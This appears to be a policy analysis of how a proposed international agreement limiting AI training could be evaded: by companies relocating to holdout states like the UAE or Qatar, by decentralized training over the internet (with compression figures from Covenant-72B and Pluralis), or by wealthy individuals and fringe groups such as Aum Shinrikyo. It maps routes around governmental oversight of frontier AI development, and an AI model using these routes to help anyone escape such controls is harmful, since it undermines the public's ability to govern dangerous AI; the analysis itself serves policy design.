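The UAE has the most generous terms. Since July 2026, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and American companies operating there, have been able to import advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). This exemption ends for the two Emirati companies on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or Washington renews its approval (EnterpriseAM, 2026, *A chip deadline and a war*). The rule does not define what becoming American would involve. Saudi Arabia's Humain has only a licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

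In November the US government approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres there and the rest to QAI, the state's AI company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). If QAI's 100,000 chips are as fast as Nvidia's Blackwells and run at 35% of peak speed, they could do 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the guess for GPT-6 Astra's training run, in about three months. Qatar has few people who could manage such a run, but a company that moved there would bring its own staff.

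In 2023 and 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle promised about $17 billion for cloud services and data centres in Malaysia. American companies there are exempt from November's licensing rule if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

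Members would have to add limits on what approved companies may train, which would be easier before delivering the chips than afterwards.

### Laws that follow people and companies

A state can make laws that bind its citizens wherever they live. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and several Chinese companies lost American engineers. Most people with careers and families in a member state would probably obey a similar ban on AI work.

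Enforcement can be slow and mild. Three former American intelligence and military personnel went to work for DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and helped it build hacking tools without the licence that American law required. In September 2021, years after the work began, they agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution.

Extradition would be harder still. Treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and training a large model would be legal in a holdout. The host could also make the engineers citizens, as UAE law has allowed for foreign scientists since 2021, and many states do not extradite their own citizens. Members could arrest engineers who travelled to their territory, but the host might retaliate. When Canada detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in December 2018, China detained two Canadians within days. All three went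 home in September 2021, after American prosecutors agreed to defer the charges against Meng.

Export rules apply to the technology rather than the person. The American rule of November 2026 covers chips in foreign data centres, but only if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another restricted country, as National Law Review explains. A company that truly changed its nationality would no longer be covered. An agreement would need a rule based on the size of the training run, regardless of who owned the company.

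Governments can also use export law to cut off access to a model. US restrictions in June kept two Anthropic models offline until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. That worked because Anthropic controlled the computers running the models. The same order would not stop a copy running in a data centre in a country that has not joined the agreement.

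Financial sanctions reach further because most international banks need access to dollars. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for handling payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba, although much of that business was legal in Europe. After a penalty like that, a bank in a third country would hesitate to serve a relocated AI company. But a host government could pay the company's staff and electricity bills from its own funds, in its own currency.

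The draft agreement combines several of these tools in Article VIII, which forbids members to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying tools and chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state would have to stop the part on its own territory, and could not use the other states' involvement as an excuse.

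MIRI wants the duty to apply to members' citizens and companies even when they are abroad, so that a researcher who moved to a non-member would still risk arrest. The duty would not bind the host's own citizens, and members would struggle to detect someone teaching colleagues in private. The duty also depends on each member enforcing it honestly. MIRI acknowledges that a member might secretly send its own research to an unmonitored country, and would then not want to catch the company involved.

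### Researchers who might leave

A relocated project might need very few people from member states. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to build a frontier model. A halt would put many of those people out of work just when a holdout would most want to hire them.

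Besides interviewing these researchers, members would keep track of where they work. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, following the example of the International Science and Technology Center, which America, Russia and others set up in the 1990s to keep Soviet weapons scientists in civilian work. There is some evidence that this approach helped. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea, but those who had received Western grants were less willing.

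Survey answers about moving are weaker evidence than actual moves. AI researchers are also much more expensive to keep, as some have reportedly received offers worth over $100 million. A grant would not match that, though the offers might fall if members banned the work that justified them.

### Three industries that used borders to avoid rules

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied designs for uranium centrifuges while working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and his partners sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Much of the business went through Dubai, where his associate Buhary Tahir ran a computer company. Tahir also ordered centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory, whose owner said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

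The sales to Libya ended after American and British intelligence traced a shipment. In October 2003 the German owner of a ship called the *BBC China* agreed to divert it to Italy, where inspectors found the Malaysian parts. Khan confessed in February 2004, received a pardon the next day and spent five years under house arrest. Malaysia held Tahir without trial until 2008.

An AI company that moved to escape the limits could divide its work as Khan's network did, with owners, engineers and chips in different countries and suppliers who did not know the purpose. Its critical hardware would be harder to replace than Khan's, because an ordinary engineering firm could make centrifuge parts but only a few companies can make advanced chips. However, inspectors would find it harder to intercept the company's knowledge, since it could send model weights over the internet, whereas they found Khan's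 parts in a ship's hold.

Crypto exchanges moved for reasons closer to an AI company's, since they wanted to avoid costly regulation while keeping their customers. BitMEX registered in the Seychelles. Binance started in China in 2017, left within months and for years claimed to have no headquarters. In 2020 American prosecutors charged BitMEX's founders, who later pleaded guilty. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the UAE, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him and BitMEX's founders in 2025.

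The prosecutors had leverage because both exchanges served Americans and wanted to keep operating. An AI company that needed customers in member countries would be exposed in the same way, but one funded by a government would not. It also took six years to bring Binance to court, and a conviction that late would punish the people who had built a dangerous model but would not have stopped them from building it.

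Shipowners escape strict rules by registering their ships in countries such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which together account for more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but does not define one. After the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, European governments stopped relying on the country of registration. Since 1982 they have jointly inspected foreign ships in their own ports and detained unsafe ones.

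Members could admit only AI services whose developers accept inspection, much as ports can require inspection of ships. MIRI proposes import bans on services from non-members. Port inspection works on ships that need those ports, but hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil since 2022 largely by avoiding them. An AI project that sold nothing in member states could also avoid inspection.

### AI companies that have moved or threatened to

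No frontier developer has yet moved abroad to escape safety rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Governments have also tried to attract companies. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) discusses Austria's hope of attracting leading laboratories after American policy disrupted Anthropic.

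Manus, a start-up from China that makes AI agents, is the clearest example of a company relocating. After raising $75 million from an American investor in May 2025, it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall*. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. Beijing reportedly barred the two founders from leaving China while it reviewed the sale, and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal. In August, Manus said it was becoming independent again, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

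Manus wanted foreign money more than freedom from safety rules. Investors called such moves "Singapore-washing", according to *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026). Beijing still had power over the founders after the company left, but it did not order the reversal until almost a year after Manus raised the money to leave. In that time, a company with a large cluster could have trained a frontier model.

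### The host's choice

A small state that hosted a frontier developer could gain skilled immigrants, a model of its own and something to sell. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export. American policy may make hosting more attractive. In November Mr Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) quotes David Bach, a business-school president, who thinks companies looking for stability could turn to the UAE.

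The host would also put its chip supply at risk. The US government has said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Emirati government already faces a milder version of this choice, since it may have to let G42 become an American company to keep its chip supply, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

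For the Gulf states, the loss of military protection might matter more. Attacks in March damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of them. A government that relies on American forces to defend its cities would have a strong reason to turn away a company trying to escape the limits. A state already under heavy sanctions would have less to lose, but would probably also have fewer chips to offer.

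The threat to stop chip deliveries would matter less once the host country had enough chips for one dangerous model. The company would also be at risk, because the host could seize the model as soon as it was finished. The company could not easily threaten to move again, since its founders could be arrested in every member state.

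## Could an open-source community train a dangerous model over the internet?

An open collective would not need a host country, because its contributors could lend chips from wherever they live and use decentralized training. Several groups have trained models this way since 2024, and the best are roughly as good as the leading open models of 2023. The groups' main obstacle used to be slow connections between contributors, but now it is a shortage of chips.

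### Why the chips normally share a building

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to process. Each group computes a small correction to every parameter, and all the groups average their corrections before processing more text. This keeps the copies identical, but the groups have to exchange an enormous amount of data at every update.

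DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. If the correction to each parameter took 32 bits, each participant would have to send about 2.7 terabytes per update and receive as much back. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take about eight days, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. Chips in a data centre can exchange corrections much faster because their links carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

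Ordinary training software makes every chip wait for the slowest to finish. Meta's Llama 3 405B run, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta owned the machines, so it could replace a faulty one and restart. A volunteer network loses machines every few minutes, and their owners may never reconnect them.

### How researchers cut the traffic

The simplest way to reduce traffic between sites is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then shares only the total change. The researchers found that sites could exchange updates once every 500 steps, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500, and lose only a little quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training computation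 by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a data centre to reach the same result.

Contributors can also shrink each update. They round the numbers to 8, 4 or even 2 bits and send only the largest changes. Each machine keeps what it did not send and adds it to its next update, so little information is lost for good. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that used these methods together with a version of DiLoCo. From every block of 4,096 changes, a machine sent the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Compared with sending everything at 32 bits, the saving was:

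**(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146**

The machines also exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, which brings the total saving to about 4,400-fold. That would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a little over one year, although each contributor would also need to download everyone else's updates.

These methods still require every contributor to have enough memory for the whole model. Another approach divides the model's layers among machines, each of which passes its intermediate results to the next, so a gaming PC can help train a model far too big for its own memory. However, data then has to cross the internet for every batch of text rather than once every few hundred steps. The start-up Pluralis reduced this traffic about a hundredfold by compressing the intermediate results. Widening a model also raises the traffic in proportion to its width but the computation in proportion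 to the square of its width, so large models spend relatively less time waiting for data.

Reinforcement learning is easier to do over the internet than pre-training. Most of the computation goes into running the model to generate attempts at a task, and each machine can do that separately with a copy that is a few updates old. For its INTELLECT-2 model, the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes, meaning contributors' machines or small clusters. The nodes generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's open QwQ-32B model rather than from scratch.

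### What groups have trained so far

A rough rule gives the size of a pre-training run: multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. For Prime Intellect's earlier INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × 10²² FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. The same rule gives the other totals in this table:

| Run | Parameters | Total FLOP | Contributors | Result |
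|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 invited nodes with 112 H100s | Comparable to a centrally trained model with 1.5 billion parameters |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | About 20 at a time, open to anyone with the hardware | Comparable to Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards | Close to a centralized run of the same design |
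| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100 chips in five American data centres | Stopped after two days |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method works. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects on which guessing would score 25%. Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, judged in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

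The run was also less of a community effort than it sounds. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blockchain company's blog post, describes more than 70 anonymous contributors on home internet connections, perhaps counting everyone who took part at some point. But the organisers expected each contributor to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a machine like that rents for about $50 an hour. Twenty such machines would cost $24,000 a day. Each machine would also count as about 20 H100-equivalents, over the limit of 16 in MIRI's draft. The organisers offered payment but still got fewer contributors than they needed, and they had to extend the training schedule.

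Pluralis-8B came much closer to a volunteer network. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the system behind it, reports that 330 contributor nodes trained the model over 40 days, alongside a few machines run by Pluralis. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a centralized cluster of H100s would have. Pluralis had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. But training Pluralis-8B took very little computation. At its pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, would take more than four years, and the 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP guessed for GPT-6 Astra would take nearly 3,000.

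Some groups have since announced larger models, but Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest decentralized pre-training run by total computation. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes its run as a test of whether the system works. To save money, his company, Macrocosmos, stopped the run after 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the number used to train Covenant-72B. The company 0G says it reached 107 billion parameters in 2025 with its own training software. TAO Daily's *Chutes (SN64) Releases Parallax, a New Blueprint for Decentralized MoE Training* reports a test with 176 billion parameters, which its developers also describe as a proof of feasibility.

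The group that took over Covenant's part of the network has tried a different training method. Contributors downloaded the current best version of the model, trained it further however they liked and submitted the result, which replaced the old version only if it predicted text measurably better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 2,163 such contests in 70 days, of which challengers won 203. The method needs very little traffic because contributors don't have to synchronize their training. The group announced a one-trillion-parameter run for May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz, but the model it published in August had 8.6 billion parameters. That model scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many parameters, though nobody has independently reproduced the score. The developers do not say whether they checked the training data for the test questions.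 The next planned model, with 110 billion parameters, still had random weights when greyAll copied its description in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

### How large could such a run become?

Slow connections would probably not prevent a much larger training run than INTELLECT-1, which used only the simpler methods. Epoch AI calculated that better compression would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. Training it would take 64 times as much computation, because larger models also need proportionately more text. Overlapping more of the communication with the computation would double the model size again and quadruple the computation. Together these steps would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but nobody has combined them all at that scale.

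Finding the chips is harder. In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but still used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier runs, which had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in a little over five years. Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last and concludes that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

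The evidence from 2026 supports that doubt. The largest runs Epoch AI counted in December 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of at least 10²⁴ FLOP by now, and no group appears to have announced one. Covenant-72B's training compute falls within the December 2025 range.

Epoch AI used two older projects to estimate how many people might eventually take part. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers for protein simulations, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second during the Covid-19 pandemic. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as GPT-4's training took. But if the network had 10,000 sites, each with a full copy of the model, and the sixfold penalty described above applied, the run would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre. Volunteers might also be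 less eager to help with a banned AI project than with medical research in a pandemic.

The other project is Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for a data centre able to train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much money a digital currency can attract.

More recently, a preprint described in Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* claims that Pearl, a blockchain that paid people for supposed AI computation, attracted the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090 graphics cards. These cards can train AI models, but the preprint says they did no useful AI work. In 16-bit arithmetic, they would equal about 11,000 H100s. If they trained a model for 90 days at 35% of peak speed, with a further loss of efficiency like Pluralis-8B's, they would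 do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So payment might bring together as much computing power as Folding@home did, but many of the cards would need better internet connections than their owners have.

Epoch AI's forecast also assumes that the frontier keeps moving. If members froze it at the level of GPT-6 Astra, a network capable of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could match that model only once the computation required had fallen 35-fold. That would take a little over three years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or about two years if it fell sixfold a year. Both estimates assume that the network already exists and loses nothing to slow connections. On present evidence, a collective that trained a model from scratch would probably not match today's best models before 2030, but it could do more harm sooner by improving published models.

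MIRI's researchers were less reassuring in May 2026. They found that developers could exceed the training limits in proposed agreements by spreading a training run across small sites, with some loss of efficiency, and called for governments to register chips. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast because the proposed limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. Training Covenant-72B took about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's draft agreement would allow.

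### Who pays, and who decides?

Training takes electricity and expensive chips, so most of these projects pay their contributors or promise them something later. Pluralis wants contributors to own a share of the finished model. It splits the model among them so that no single contributor holds all the weights, and anyone who wanted to use it would have to go through the network. The companies that write the software depend on investors. Nous Research, which is training a 40-billion-parameter model with invited contributors, reportedly raised $50 million in 2025 from Paradigm, a firm that invests in cryptocurrency.

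Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in a digital currency called TAO. Bittensor consists of many subnets, each devoted to one task. On the subnet that trained Covenant-72B, a program called a validator tested whether each contributor's update improved the model on sample text, chose the best updates and ranked contributors for payment. Participants therefore didn't need to trust the contributors, but they did need to trust the validator and the people who controlled the network's rules.

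That trust broke down in April 2026, when Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a system that its supporters sold as decentralized. Three people jointly managed upgrades to the network, and Mr Dare claimed that Mr Steeves effectively controlled all three, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He also alleged that Mr Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets. Mr Steeves replied that he had no power to do that, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. TAO fell 15% within two hours of the announcement, and a lower price means lower pay for everybody running a chip.

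Mr Steeves predicted that the dispute would lead to subnets that ran without a leader. BlockEden.xyz says contributors restarted Covenant's three subnets from its published code. But Mr Steeves is the first author of the technical report on Teutonic-I, the model that followed. BlockEden.xyz also describes a proposal to give more votes to people who lock up their TAO for months or years. This would discourage founders from selling and leaving, but also give more power to the largest long-term holders.

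### Could anyone switch it off?

If no single person runs a project, nobody can end it alone. Alexander Long of Pluralis called this the no-off problem in 2024. He argued that decentralized training would nevertheless reduce the risks from advanced AI, because anyone could watch and join the work, whereas leading companies train their models in private.

Projects so far have been easier to stop than the no-off problem suggests. Pluralis-8B had no central machine directing each training step, but every node needed short-lived credentials from a single admission service run by Pluralis, which could remove any node by refusing to renew them. Covenant-72B depended on its validator and on Cloudflare, an American company whose servers stored the contributors' updates. A court in a member state could have interrupted either run with an order to one or two companies.

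Contributors could rebuild those parts elsewhere, as they did with Covenant's subnets when the company left. But they did so while the work was legal and TAO traded openly. Members of an agreement could ban exchanges from trading TAO and cloud companies from renting chips to the project. Bitcoin's history suggests that such bans have to cover many countries. When China banned mining in 2021, Bitcoin's computing power fell by about half, but it recovered within about six months as miners moved, many of them to the United States. A ban by both China and the United States would leave an AI project with fewer places to go.

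An open project would be easier for police to investigate because it has to advertise, publish its software and tell newcomers how to connect. Pluralis's public dashboard showed where its nodes were. Investigators could join the run themselves, and internet providers could often identify the contributors' connections. Prosecuting hundreds of people for lending a graphics card would be slow, especially if some of them lived in holdout states, but member states could concentrate on the few people with large clusters, a group that included almost everyone in Covenant's run.

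Members could also disrupt an open run by joining it. Macrocosmos's training system collapsed almost immediately when it first opened to the public in June 2025, partly because of deliberate attacks. Developers have since improved their defences. Covenant's validator rejected updates that made the model worse, and its software limited how far any one contributor could change the model. A government would probably have more skill and patience than those early attackers.

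A group could avoid most of this attention by inviting only people it trusted, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1, but it would then have far fewer chips. INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 nodes, with 112 H100s in total. Those chips would take about 570 years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run at 35% of peak speed. A secret collective would therefore need a few contributors with very large clusters, and would start to look like a company.

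## Could a rich individual or a fringe group build one?

One rich person could buy a larger cluster than most volunteer networks could gather, and would not have to advertise for contributors. Very few people could afford to build a frontier model, but hundreds of thousands could pay for a training run that breaks the limits in MIRI's draft.

### How many people have the money?

Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, reports that the research firm Altrata counted fewer than 3,800 billionaires, 29 of whom had more than $50 billion each. Altrata also puts about half a million people above $30 million. The 2026 Forbes list has 3,428 billionaires, including 20 people with more than $100 billion, according to Outlook Business' *From Elon Musk to Mukesh Ambani* (2026). The table compares these numbers with the cost of training, assuming that nobody would spend much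 more than a third of their fortune:

| Project | Rough cost | People who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | $1–2 million | At least 500,000 |
| Developing a model with 10²⁵ FLOP | $50–250 million | About 3,500 |
| Developing a model like GPT-6 Astra | $4–17 billion | At least 29 |
| Matching Anthropic's research computing for three years | $36 billion | About 20 |

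If the earlier guess at GPT-6 Astra's size is right, renting chips for the final run would cost $0.8–1.7 billion. The rest of that estimate covers experiments and other research, in the proportions Denain and Wu found. The last row comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from it that the company spent at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing for training, research and its own use of its models.

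Most of these fortunes are held in shares rather than cash. Scripps News' *Forbes 2026 World's Billionaires list is here* (2026) lists the eight richest people, and seven of them owe their wealth to American companies that build AI or supply it with chips or data centres: Tesla and SpaceX, Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia. Directors and large shareholders of listed American companies must report share sales within two business days, so any of them who sold $10 billion of shares would attract attention. If the United States were a member of the agreement, it could also freeze the shares of anyone who defied it. That threat would be weaker against someone who had already moved the money to a state outside the agreement.

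### What xAI needed besides money

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the best example of how quickly a rich founder can reach the frontier. In April 2024 builders began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into a data centre, Colossus 1. By 2 September it had 100,000 H100-equivalents and had cost $5.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. It had twice as many by February 2025, when xAI, then about two years old, released Grok-3, which had the largest training run known at the time.

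A newcomer would now need a bigger site to do the same. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading machines doubled every year. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's second site, to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026.

SpaceX, Mr Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's AI division made capital investments of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the company's prospectus for investors, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It spent another $15.8 billion in the second quarter, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026). The total over those 18 months is about $36 billion, or roughly 4% of Mr Musk's fortune, which Forbes valued at $839 billion.

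Even so, he did not pay for it alone. *Elon Musk's AI startup is losing billions* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that xAI had sold more than $40 billion of shares by early 2026. Half of that came in a single round whose backers included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Nvidia, xAI's main chip supplier.

xAI also depended on companies and officials who could have refused to help. SpaceX buys its AI processors order by order, without long-term contracts, from a few suppliers that themselves rely on a few factories. It plans to build a chip factory with Tesla but expects to keep buying a significant share of its chips from others. If the United States told Nvidia to stop selling to a project like this, the project would stop growing almost immediately.

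xAI needed permission from the authorities for its electricity. It ran its Memphis site partly on gas turbines, which civil-rights groups protested. It then bought a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit, according to The Decoder's *SemiAnalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. Lenient officials, as well as money, therefore helped xAI build in 122 days. Under an agreement, a government could refuse the permit.

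Staff proved harder to keep than chips. The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026) reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers left in the months after the merger, and Mr Musk said in March that he was rebuilding the company. In April SpaceX, which had about a gigawatt of AI computing, agreed to give some of it to Cursor, which makes programming tools, in return for some of Cursor's staff, data and know-how. By May it had also agreed to rent Colossus capacity to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month.

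### A small laboratory with billions

Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, has plenty of skill and far fewer chips. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion, and it had around 20 employees that spring.

That money would rent enough chips for one final training run like the one guessed for GPT-6 Astra, but it would not cover the whole project, which is estimated at $4 billion or more. The laboratory would have to find methods that needed much less computation than OpenAI's. It had released no model by the end of 2025, so outsiders could not judge its progress. A laboratory with no customers also gives regulators fewer signs to follow than xAI did.

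Safe Superintelligence was small but still depended on larger companies. Google agreed in 2025 to supply it with AI chips. One of its three founders left for Meta that summer, a loss that matters more in a team of 20 than in a company of thousands.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-documented fringe group to pursue weapons of mass destruction. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied its weapons programmes for CNAS in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They interviewed important members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

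Shoko Asahara started the group as a yoga school in 1984. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan. It made money from donations and businesses, including computer shops, and some estimates put its wealth as high as $1 billion. It recruited trained scientists. Masami Tsuchiya, its chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied virology as a graduate student.

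Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. In 1990 members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin from trucks around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 1993 they released anthrax bacteria from the roof of their building there, but the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

The sect's chemists did better. They made the nerve agent sarin and used it in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. On 20 March 1995, members released it on five Tokyo subway trains. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that 13 people died and more than 5,500 were injured. The sect had also built a factory to make about 70 tonnes of sarin, but it never worked properly.

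Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, attributed the difference to tacit skill, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum had enough money for both programmes, but Endo had trained in working with viruses, not bacteria.

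Training a large AI model takes both kinds of knowledge. A small group can copy published code and weights exactly, which Endo could not do with a bacterial culture, and the training software shows within hours whether the model is improving. But few people know how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. Aum's chemists succeeded with small batches but failed at the factory, and an inexperienced AI team would probably also find scale the hardest part.

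The Japanese authorities had several chances to stop Aum. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer working against the sect, and his wife and baby son. Investigators found an Aum badge in the family's home, but police made no arrests for the murders until 1995. After the Matsumoto attack, police suspected a local man, though the gas had left his wife in a coma. They were also wary of investigating a legally recognised religion, and regional forces each held different pieces of the evidence.

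In late 1994 police found traces of a sarin by-product in soil near Aum's compound. A newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995, and Aum hurriedly destroyed its sarin and disguised the factory. Aum then learned that police planned to raid it in late March, made a new, impure batch, and attacked the subway two days before the raid. Inspectors who approached a suspicious AI project clumsily might likewise prompt the group to use whatever model it already had.

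Danzig and colleagues do not find Aum's failures reassuring, and compare groups like it to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), however, describes public figures who expected a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years, and no attack on the scale they feared had happened by then.

A single skilled insider may be more dangerous than a rich group. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, though he died before any trial and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, one trained person with the right strain killed people with anthrax, which Aum's whole programme failed to do. Similarly, an engineer who copied a frontier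 model's weights would have the model without needing a billionaire's money or a training run.

### What private builders say they want

Members would need to know what private builders want, because a threat that stops one may not stop another. Profit is the easiest motive to influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the prospectus describes a plan to have AI improve AI, and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will not slow down on its own. But a company like this has a lot to lose from fines and lost customers, and might accept a limit that also bound its competitors.

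Hardly anyone gives fame as a reason for building AI in print. The closest published statement may come from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's models. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He left Google in 2023 and has since warned about the dangers of AI, so a person who gives this reason can change course.

Several founders have said their own project is the safe one. Anthropic argued in 2023 that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. The same year Mr Musk said an AI that tried to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because it would find them interesting. Someone who believes this could see a ban as making the world less safe, and might defy it with a clear conscience. Members could offer such people a place in a supervised research programme.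 The offer would also test whether they would accept inspection.

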